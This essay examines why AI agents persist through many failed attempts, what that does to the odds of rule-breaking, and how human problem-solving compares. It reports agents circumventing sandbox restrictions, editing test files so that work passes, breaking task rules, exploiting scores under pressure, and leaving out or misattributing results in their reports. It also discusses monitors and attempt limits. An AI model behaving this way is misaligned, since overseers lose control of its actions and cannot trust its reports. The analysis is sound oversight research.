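# Persistent trial-and-error search by AI agents, how it differs from human problem-solving, and what it means for oversight

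## What a long agent run is and what persistence means

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, chooses an action such as a command or a web request, sees the result, and chooses again. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, uses nearly the same definition. A chatbot answers once and waits for the next message, but an agent can work for hours or days and may try and discard hundreds of approaches to one problem. Persistence here means the tendency to keep trying after failures instead of stopping, reporting the failure or asking for help.

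OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a technical restriction. The new one often kept trying, and sometimes tried to get around the restriction. OpenAI attributes the model's usefulness on hard, open-ended problems to the same persistence. This raises the questions of how such a search differs from the way a person works on a problem, and who can follow it when the record of a single run may hold thousands of actions.

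### One run, from instruction to report

Take a made-up case. A billing program crashes whenever it has to find the date one month after 31 January, because there is no 31 February. A developer gives the bug to an agent, with the instruction to make all forty tests pass and to leave the test files alone. (A test is a small program that checks whether the code gives the right answer.)

The instruction goes to the harness, the software around the model. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, lists what the harness adds: the control loop, a place to run commands, a memory, and rules for retrying and recovering after an error. Here the harness sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model writes out some reasoning, its chain of thought, which says that the fault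 is probably in the function that adds a month. It then names an action, which is to run the tests. The harness runs them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep the agent's actions from reaching other systems. Thirty-eight tests pass and two fail, and the harness adds this output to the text that the model will read next.

The model first changes the function so that an impossible date moves back by one day. Both tests still fail, since 30 February does not exist either. Next it caps February at 28 days. One of the two tests now passes, but the other concerns a leap year and expects the 29th. On the third attempt, the model looks up the real last day of the month. All forty tests pass, and the model writes a short final report and stops.

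A run, which researchers also call a trajectory, is everything from the instruction to the report. This run included three attempts. The transcript, or log, is the stored record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results.

Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. A token budget limits how many tokens a model may use on a task, which matters in long runs because it also limits the number of attempts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sets both a token limit and a time limit in its tests. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff check afterwards whether the budget was large enough.

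The other part is the monitor, a program (usually another model) that reads the agent's actions or reasoning and flags or stops what looks wrong. Suppose the billing agent, after three hundred failed attempts, edits a test file to make the test pass. Opening a file, changing a line and saving it are ordinary steps for a programmer. They are wrong here because of an instruction given at the start of the run. For this reason, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.

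The billing case shows little persistence because the third attempt worked. Persistence would be easier to see if the tests needed a software package that the sandbox had no permission to download. No edit to the date function would help. The agent could report the missing package after two tries, or it could use the rest of its budget trying other ways to make the tests pass.

### What a long run loses on the way

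A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a run, the text in this window is its only record of its earlier actions, unless the harness provides another. Every action adds text, so a long run eventually outgrows the window.

Quality declines before the hard limit is reached. In the usual design of language models, each token can attend to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of token pairs. Anthropic's engineers report that models recall details from the text less accurately as it grows, an effect called "context rot". They found it in all models, though it is milder in some. Anthropic therefore tells developers that an agent may get less out of each token well before it reaches the limit. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which models used information from the middle of a long text less reliably than information near its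 ends.

The common remedy is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the harness has the model summarise the run so far and starts a fresh window with the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details in the summary and drops repetitive tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic's engineers warn that cutting too much can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later.

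Summaries can affect persistence by leaving out failed attempts or instructions. If the summary omits that capping February at 28 days failed in leap years, the agent may well try it again. If it omits the developer's instruction to leave the test files alone, the agent keeps working without that limit. OpenAI saw something similar to the second case. Its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and training the long-running model specifically for this kept it within its instructions for longer. OpenAI does not trace the forgetting to summaries in particular, so compaction is only a plausible cause.

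Another remedy is for the agent to write notes in a file outside the context window and read them later. In Anthropic's example, its model Claude played a Pokémon game, keeping exact tallies over thousands of steps and mapping the regions it had explored. After each context reset, it read its notes and continued. Notes preserve only what the model wrote down, and it can easily leave out a list of failed ideas.

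Chen and colleagues separate three properties that writers on agents often treat as one: the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can read at once (its context window), and whether a system keeps information from one step or session to the next. A harness that heavily summarises earlier steps can carry a very long task through a short window, at some risk of error. Even a model with a huge window may start every session with no information from earlier ones.

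### Where persistence comes from

Five hundred attempts in a transcript may come from a trait of the model or from something quite different, and the remedy depends on the cause.

Training is one possible reason that agents persist. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what the model produces, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The score is often a single pass or fail at the end. A run that fails forty times and then passes therefore scores the same as one that passes at once, unless the designers penalise length, while a run that stops early with an honest account of the obstacle receives no credit. Such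 training would probably favour persistence, though this is an inference from the scoring rule. OpenAI's comparison of its older and newer models is consistent with that inference but does not separate the effect of training from everything else that changed between them.

The harness can produce persistence on its own. Models also stop too soon, and Chen and colleagues list declaring a half-finished job done among the typical failures on long tasks. An engineer can guard against this with a few lines of code. Whenever the model reports that it has finished, the harness runs the tests, and if one fails, it sends the model back to work with the error message. A model that would have stopped after three attempts might then make three hundred. If the harness ends the run only when the tests pass, the model also has no way to report that the task is impossible. Chen and colleagues note that the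 same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and they list separating the model's contribution from the harness's among the field's open measurement problems. It is similarly difficult to tell how much of an agent's persistence comes from the model and how much from the harness.

The remaining cause is the number of agents. A lead agent can split a problem among sub-agents that work in parallel, each with its own context window. Together they can try hundreds of approaches even if none of them is persistent. In Anthropic's description, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. This keeps the lead agent's window clear, but a person who reads only the lead agent's log will miss most of the dead ends, which stay in the sub-agents' logs. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four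 agents at the same time, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those agents may have been working on separate problems, but large numbers of agents did work on the same one in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

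### Searching and repeating

A long series of attempts is a search only if the agent learns from its failures. In the billing case, the first failure ruled out moving back a single day, and the second ruled out any fixed length for February. An agent that caps February at 28 days in one file, then in another, then under a new function name also makes three attempts, but it learns nothing from them. Someone has to read what changed between attempts to tell the two cases apart, because the number of attempts is the same.

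METR makes a related distinction when it defines a long task. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. This kind of work depends on the record of failures that compaction can lose.

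It also depends on feedback from outside the model. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it alone. A failed test shows them that something needs correcting. In deliberate search methods, a program keeps several partial solutions and returns to an earlier one when a branch fails. These methods are a small part of the literature, and only nine papers in the survey's corpus fall mainly in that category. Most agents "search" only by repeating their ordinary loop after a failure.

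### How long runs last, and how long the tasks are

Running time and task length are different quantities, and writers often confuse them.

Public figures for how long agents run are imprecise. Anthropic's guide describes continuous work lasting tens of minutes to several hours, while OpenAI describes actions that unfold over hours, days or even weeks. iXBT also reports OpenAI's measure of total use, which rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day, where a workday is eight hours of continuous work by an agent. The higher figure equals about 46 hours of agent work per researcher per day, so it must combine the work of several agents and doesn't show how long any single run lasts.

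Task length is what METR's time horizon measures. The 50% time horizon of an agent is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

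P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, P(t) the agent's chance of success, h the 50% horizon and β a number that fixes how steeply the chances fall as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. The 80% horizon works out as h divided by 4^(1/β), so the flatter the curve, the further it lies below the 50% horizon.

METR says its time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time an agent spends on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A one-week horizon therefore does not mean that the agent worked for a week, and it does not show how many attempts the agent made. The horizon is also an average, and success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third,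 failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's test could measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, and that only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long. It also reports that one model's horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements using far longer tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays the main result from The Information, which is that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles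 roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor applies to the newest figure, a 40-hour week, the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. A tenfold increase in the horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes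 to 5 hours.

A stronger objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check, while most paid work, as METR itself says, is messier. Figures from inside companies are much lower. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on such work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. These horizons are compatible with OpenAI's success rates if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two October figures gives a 50% success rate at a little over two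 hours and 80% at roughly a quarter of an hour. The fit is rough because it uses only two points, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved. Still, agents often fail at the work these companies actually give them, even on tasks that would take a person only an afternoon, so it matters what they do after a failure.

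## What repeated attempts do to the odds

A small chance of success grows large over many attempts. Suppose that an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt and that no attempt affects another. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A developer who watched only the first ten attempts would probably conclude the agent could not do the task. The same calculation applies to other events with a small chance of happening each time, such as a false alarm from a monitor or an action the developer has forbidden.

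### Tasks of mixed difficulty

The best-known measurements come from models that are now old. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times, starting fresh each time, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, they stopped at 250 attempts to save money. One openly available model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. A much smaller model solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

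Both gains are large but far smaller than the formula predicts. If every bug had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 25 attempts would have fixed almost 99% of them. By the same calculation, the small model would have solved 86% of its problems instead of 7%.

The shortfall arises because the average doesn't show how much the tasks vary in difficulty. In a set where half the tasks have p = 10% and half have p = 0.1%, the average is about 5%. If every task had that average chance, an agent would solve 93% of them within 50 attempts each. In the mixed set it would solve only 52%, solving nearly all of the easy tasks but one in twenty of the hard ones. Even with 1,000 attempts per task, it would solve 82%.

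Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general shape, using the earlier data on 128 mathematics problems. On any single problem, doubling the number of attempts squares the chance of failure, so 10% becomes 1%. Across the whole set, the failure rate followed a power law, which means that each doubling only divided it by a fixed number. (Strictly, the law holds for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once failures are rare.) If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after n attempts is

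∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

and doubling the attempts roughly halves the failures. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), and essentially only then. The return on extra attempts therefore depends on how many nearly hopeless tasks the set contains.

Some tasks may be impossible for a model, however many times it tries. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, one family of models solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. But 10,000 failures on a problem are too few to tell whether the chance of success per attempt is zero or 1 in 100,000.

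More attempts help only if there is a way to identify the right answer. Tests do this for code, at least roughly. On mathematics word problems without such a check, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when a majority vote or a scoring model had to pick the answer, the success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### A second way for a run to end

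An attempt can also reach the goal in a way the developer has forbidden. In the billing case, the agent could edit a test file instead of fixing the date function. Suppose each attempt solves the task properly with probability p, reaches the goal by a forbidden route with probability q, and otherwise fails. The run ends the first time an attempt reaches the goal by either route.

For the run to end by the forbidden route on attempt k, the k − 1 attempts before it must all have failed, which has probability (1 − p − q)^(k−1). Multiplying by q and adding up the terms for k = 1 to n gives

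[q/(p + q)] · [1 − (1 − p − q)^n]

The first bracket is the forbidden route's share of the endings that occur within n attempts. The second is the chance that the run ends in either way within those attempts. The table shows three cases with q = 0.1%, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Task | p | Attempts allowed | Average attempts made | Chance of ending by the forbidden route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
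| Solvable | 5% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Impossible | 0 | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| Impossible | 0 | 1,000 | 632 | 63% |

The chance in the last column is q times the average number of attempts. The agent has the same tendency to break the rule in all three cases. A solvable task is fairly safe even with a limit of 1,000 attempts, because a proper solution usually ends the run after about 20. On an impossible task, the run ends only when the agent reaches the limit or takes the forbidden route.

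A developer rarely knows in advance which tasks are impossible, so the limit on attempts has to suit a mix of solvable and impossible tasks. Suppose 78% of the tasks are solvable, with a 5% chance of a proper solution on each attempt, and the rest are impossible. With 1,000 attempts allowed, about 15% of all runs end by the forbidden route, and nine in ten of those are runs on impossible tasks. With 50 attempts allowed, only 2.5% of all runs end that way, but the agent properly solves 71% of the tasks instead of 76%.

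### When a searcher should stop

Someone who doesn't know whether a task is solvable has two reasons to stop trying. Attempts cost something, and each failure is evidence that the task has no solution. Let b be the believed probability that the task is solvable, V the value of a solution and c the cost of one attempt. Another attempt is worth making while

b · p · V > c

Bayes' rule lowers b after each failure. Starting from b₀, the belief after n failures is

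b = b₀(1 − p)^n / [b₀(1 − p)^n + 1 − b₀]

With b₀ = 78% and p = 5%, it falls to 56% after 20 failures, 21% after 50 and 2% after 100.

Suppose that a solution is worth 40 hours of a programmer's time and that each attempt takes her an hour. She should stop after 25 failures, when b drops below one half. If an agent's attempt costs a thousandth as much, the agent should stop after 173 failures by the same rule. If attempts cost nothing, the agent should never stop. Evidence that the task is impossible still accumulates, but b never reaches zero, so another attempt is always worth more than it costs.

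These stopping points also depend on knowing how hard the task would be if it were solvable. If p could instead be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, the programmer should stop after 9 failures, because most solvable tasks would have been solved by then, but the cheap agent should stop only after 374. A very long string of failures is now weaker evidence that the task is unsolvable, because it may just be extremely hard.

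Even when attempts are free, the risk of harm can give a searcher a reason to stop. If the forbidden route does harm L, another attempt is worth making only while b · p · V > c + q · L. With c = 0, q = 0.1% and L ten times V, the searcher should stop after 52 failures. An agent follows this rule only if it gives L some weight. Training that scores only a final pass may not teach it to do that, in which case the developer has to set the limit.

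Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a similar problem in which the bad outcome is an honest mistake, a program that passes a weak set of tests but fails a more thorough one. They assume that tasks are either easy or hard, so each rejected attempt makes it more likely that the task is hard. With their figures for one small language model, the chance that a task is easy drops from 58% to 17% after one rejection. The first attempt has a 56% chance of producing a correct program that the tests accept and an 11% chance of producing a wrong one that they accept. If the first two attempts are rejected, these chances are 15% and 21% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even if computing is free.

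In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments on short programming tasks, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared when the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one. However, the best limit varies a good deal. For some models, wrong answers became more common only slowly as attempts went on, so more attempts were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference between models.

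When many tasks share one budget of attempts, each try at a hopeless task leaves one fewer for the others. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compares two strategies for a small model given 1,319 school arithmetic problems and 1,319 attempts. Working on each problem until it was solved solved 34% of them, while giving up on hard problems and moving on solved 81%. With three times the budget, the strategies reached 98% and 99%, respectively. At intermediate budgets, imperfect checking improved the first strategy's results, because wrongly accepting an answer to a hard problem let the model move on.

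### Picking the best of many results

Many tasks end in a score rather than a pass or a fail, and an agent that has collected 100 scores must choose which to report. Suppose 100 versions of a program are equally good and their measured scores differ only by random noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest score will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. With ten versions it will be about 1.5 standard deviations above, and with 10,000 about 3.9.

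In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a standard set of software bugs and found that scores varied between repeats of the same agent, with standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points. With that much variation, the best of 100 identical agents would look almost four points better than it is. They warn that published improvements of two to three points may be entirely noise.

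Repeated attempts also make false findings more likely in significance tests. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level gives a false finding one time in twenty. The chance of at least one false finding rises to 64% in 20 independent tests and 79% in 30.

The effect appears in agents' work. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), agents searched for good settings for a neural network that solves a physics equation. One setting produced an error of 0.00066 during the search, but all ten later retrainings with it produced higher errors. Another setting, chosen by a different measure, still performed well when retrained. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) covers 5,024 runs of small coding agents. Three modified agents had led their trial rounds, but on new tasks two of them did slightly worse than the original,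 and the third gained 4.1 points, which the paper reports as too uncertain to count as an improvement.

Real improvements may be hard to pick out. In *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a model wrote 100 sets of instructions meant to improve an agent, and the researchers tested each set 16 times on each of ten tasks. Some sets helped, but one or two runs were not enough to reliably tell them from the harmful ones.

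Correcting for the number of comparisons reduces false findings, but a crude correction also loses much of the benefit of repeated attempts. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compares rules for agents that repeatedly modify themselves and test each change on the same benchmark. Over 30 runs, best-score selection, which keeps whatever scores best, improved the agents by an average of 7.0 points, as did the paper's own, stricter rule. A standard correction, which tightens the threshold in proportion to the number of tests, improved them by only 2.4 points. In three of those runs, best-score selection adopted 35 changes, six of them false improvements, while the paper's rule adopted ten, none of them false. The agents ended up about equally good, but best-score selection left a less accurate record of which changes had helped.

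### What agents report

Readers of an agent's final report can account for its choosing the best of many results only if the report gives the number of attempts. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often left this number out in InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of machine-learning research. The agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection the task did not allow.

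Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers in 18 research papers that agents had written for another benchmark. Of the numbers without proper support, about four in five were real results that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Searching the agent's files for the number usually misses these errors because the number is there, and 87% to 95% of the misattributed values passed this check.

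Papers from longer runs scored lower for integrity across all nine agents, but the relation disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared runs of the same agent. This suggests that the agents that worked longer were also the less reliable ones, rather than that long runs made papers less honest by producing more results to confuse or choose among. Misattribution also does not prove deliberate selection, since human scientists make many such errors by accident.

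Other evidence is more favourable. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read the logs and code of two research projects that agents had carried out and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude declined to lead with its strongest result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Claude had still taken those looks. The paper cautions that its results do not establish that Claude models resist selecting favourable results.

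Users can also push agents towards selecting favourable results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped company staff analyse trials of product changes. In some sessions it recommended dropping the readings from unfavourable days. Each extra comparison took seconds, so the effort that once limited such searching had almost gone. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) adds that readers can seldom detect the selection from the final report alone. Scientists usually guard against it by registering their analysis before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this fails in studies of language models, because a researcher can run the experiment in private before registering it.

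Choosing the best of several results can bring a real improvement. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents 312 times to improve the same program for predicting flight delays. They scored each resulting program on a million flights the agents had never seen, so very little of the difference between scores was due to noise. Keeping the best of three rule-abiding attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. On flights from a later year, though, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code.

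Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Someone who kept the top scorer from ten randomly drawn runs would have picked a rule-breaker about one time in five, and from 100 runs about nine times in ten. Selecting by score can thus turn a rare violation into the usual result, even if no single agent persists for long. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend rejecting rule-breaking runs before comparing scores.

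### How far the assumptions hold

The formulas treat attempts as independent, with fixed p and q. All three assumptions fail to some extent, and in different directions.

The repeated-sampling experiments restarted the model for each attempt, but attempts within one run share a history, so those results do not carry over directly to the hundredth attempt of a single run. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on questions that required moving step by step through a network of facts. Runs that began with a wrong step rarely recovered. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the methods they were comparing did equally well, and when they forced a misleading one, all of them failed. The tasks were artificial and the model was far weaker than current agents, but a simple calculation shows how a bad start can change the odds. Suppose that half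 of all runs start from an idea that can never work, and the other half have a 2% chance of success per attempt. The average chance per attempt is 1%, yet 300 attempts in one run succeed only 50% of the time, instead of the 95% expected if each attempt had an independent 1% chance. Three fresh runs of 100 attempts each succeed 82% of the time.

Learning from failures raises the odds of success. If p, the chance of success on each attempt, starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure, the chance of success within 40 attempts is 70%, compared with 33% without learning. An agent that changes its approach after failures can therefore succeed much more often than the formula predicts, although one that repeats itself succeeds less often.

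The value of q also seems to depend on the situation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite experiments by a different Chen and colleagues (2026), in which a user pressed agents round after round for a higher score. Agents under more pressure exploited the scoring earlier, and explicitly telling them not to exploit it mostly stopped them. Repeated failure may have an effect like pressure, though those experiments did not test this. If q started at 0.1% and rose by 0.001 percentage points with each failure, an agent given 20 attempts at an impossible task would still take the forbidden route about 2% of the time. An agent given 1,000 attempts would almost always take it, compared with 63% of the time if q stayed at 0.1%.

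Differences between runs would instead lower the share of long runs that end badly. If nine runs in ten never consider the forbidden route and the tenth has q = 1%, the average q is again 0.1%, but only 10% of the long runs end badly.

### How data could refute the model

The cleanest test would run the same agent many times on a single impossible task and record the attempt at which each run ended. If q, the chance of taking the forbidden route on any one attempt, stays at 0.1%, about 9.5% of the runs still going should take that route in each block of 100 attempts. If that share grows, failures are probably pushing q up. If it shrinks, q probably differs between runs from the start.

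On a solvable task, the proportion of runs that end by the forbidden route should be the same whether they end on the fifth attempt or the fiftieth. Researchers would have to check this one task at a time, because in a set of tasks of mixed difficulty, the easy ones finish early and the proportion rises with the number of attempts even if the agent's behaviour never changes. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern with wrong programs.

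The model also predicts that cutting the limit from 1,000 attempts to 500 would lower the share of forbidden endings on the impossible task from 63% to 39% and leave it at 2% on the solvable one. A similar drop on both tasks would be evidence against the model.

Short tests are a poor guide to q. If an agent never takes the forbidden route in fifty test runs of 20 attempts each, or 1,000 attempts in total, q could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 95% of runs of 1,000 attempts on an impossible task would end with the agent taking the forbidden route.

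## How people search for solutions and when they give up

A rational searcher weighs the time and effort of another attempt against the chance that it will succeed. People sometimes behave roughly like this, but in some experiments they keep working on hopeless tasks, and in others they underestimate what they would gain by continuing. They also make few attempts, so their success depends heavily on which ones they think of.

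### Searching a problem space

The psychologists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell gave the standard account of how people solve problems. In *Human Problem Solving*, they wanted a theory that would predict a person's performance on a given task and explain which processes produced it. They proposed that people search a problem space. Young (2022) compares this search to finding the way out of a maze. The space contains every position the person could be in, and operators are the moves that lead from one position to the next.

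Suppose you have a seven-litre jug, a three-litre jug, a tap and a sink, and you need exactly five litres in the large jug. A position is the amount of water in each jug. The operators are filling a jug, emptying it, and pouring one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. From two empty jugs, you can reach only 20 positions with these operators, so a computer could visit them all.

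A person is more likely to use what Newell and Simon called means-ends analysis. You compare the present position with the goal and look for a move that reduces the difference. If something prevents that move, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. A full seven-litre jug holds two litres too many. Pouring from it into the empty three-litre jug would remove three litres, but if the small jug already held one litre, pouring would remove only two. The subgoal is therefore to get one litre into the small jug. You fill the large jug, use the small one to throw away three litres twice, and pour the remaining litre into the small jug. Then you refill the large jug and top up the small one from it, which leaves five litres in the large jug after eight moves.

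Part of this route seems to lead away from the goal. After two moves the large jug holds four litres, one less than the goal, but the next steps reduce that to one litre and then to none. Someone who accepts only moves that bring the large jug closer to five litres will get stuck at four.

The jug puzzle has an obvious end, but many searches do not. Someone looking for a flat can't see every flat in the city, and the next one might always be better. In such cases, people set a standard and take the first option that meets it, which Simon called satisficing. In his account, the standard rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

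### Getting stuck

In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments on how past success narrows a search. His participants had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* lists nine problems, including these four:

| Problem | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Goal (quarts) | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | B − A − 2C |
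| 7 | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | B − A − 2C, or A − C |
| 8 | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | B − A − 2C, or A + C |
| 9 | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | A − C |

Problems 2 to 6 can all be solved by filling jar B, then pouring from it to fill jar A once and jar C twice. This method still works on problems 7 and 8, but each also has a much shorter solution. Luchins found that people kept using methods from earlier problems even when a more efficient one was available (recounted in Binz and Schulz, 2021). Psychologists call this the set effect, or *Einstellung*. Using the long method counts as a set effect only if it is more common among people who did the practice problems than among people who skipped them.

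Using the familiar method on problems 7 and 8 may not be a mistake, since looking for a shorter one also takes time. Problem 9 is a better test of whether the habit does harm, because the familiar method gives 42 quarts instead of 25. The habit has hindered anyone who fails problem 9 after the practice problems but would have solved it without them. *Einstellung defused* compared versions of the task with and without real jars in two experiments, and found that *Einstellung* weakened when people handled the jars at a sink.

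Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, argues that Newell and Simon's theory needs a concept of strength to explain why people improve with practice. The same process could also produce the set effect, if each success strengthens a method and makes the person more likely to choose it again.

People reach an impasse when they run out of moves that look promising. *What makes an insight problem?* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2003) uses four experiments to study how people's rules of thumb for choosing moves, and their ideas of the goal, help make insight puzzles difficult. The jug puzzle shows how a sensible rule of thumb can cause an impasse. People also find it hard to tell how long an impasse will last. *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2015) cites an experiment in which people solving mathematics problems could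 tell when they were getting close, while people solving insight puzzles had little idea until just before the answer came to them.

People who are stuck on a puzzle can sometimes solve it by dropping a restriction that the puzzle never imposed. In the nine-dot problem, people have to join nine dots arranged in a square with four straight lines, without lifting the pen. The lines must extend outside the square, and many people act as if the instructions forbid this, although they don't. The theory of search explains dropping the restriction less well, because it describes moves within a space that the person has already settled on. Ohlsson argues that the theory leaves questions open and is not yet a complete account of human problem-solving.

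Questioning restrictions can also lead people to break real ones. In river-crossing puzzles, people must ferry a group across a river under rules about who may be together, and they sometimes make illegal moves. Knowles and Delaney (2005), in *Lasting reductions in illegal moves following increasing their cost*, found that increasing the penalty for these moves produced a lasting reduction in them. This suggests that some illegal moves come from carelessness or a lack of incentive to check the rules, rather than an inability to follow them.

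### Working on problems with no solution

In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan (2011) told people accurately how likely a water-jar problem was to be solvable, then gave them problems that had no solution. Across three experiments, people worked longer when a solution was more likely and when the puzzle had more possible positions. *I Choose to Opt-Out of Answering*, a study of why some people give up more readily than others, expresses Payne and Duggan's rule as PG − C, where P is the perceived chance that the problem is solvable, G is the perceived gain from solving it and C is the perceived cost of trying. As the result approaches zero, people become more inclined to give up. The rule closely resembles the rational stopping rule, except that all the quantities are the person's own impressions.

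People also compare tasks with each other. In *Discretionary Task Interleaving* (Payne, Duggan and Neth, 2007), people made words from two sets of letters and could switch freely between them. They spent more time on the set that yielded more words, but they waited longer after their last word before leaving the less productive set. This may be reasonable, because words come more slowly from that set, so a long gap is weaker evidence that none are left.

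Coldren (2023) reports a very different result in *Conditions under which college students cease learning*. Students saw pairs of shapes and had to work out which feature, such as a particular colour or form, earned a "correct" each time. In one problem there was no such feature, and only half the trials could earn a "correct", whatever the student chose. Students could quit at any time before the problem ended at 64 trials. Of 67 students told to get as many correct answers in a row as possible, 69% continued to the limit. In a second experiment, 39 students were told to continue until they felt confident they had solved the problem, and 74% reached the limit. Across five experiments, quitting increased only when Coldren added time demands or made rewards less available.

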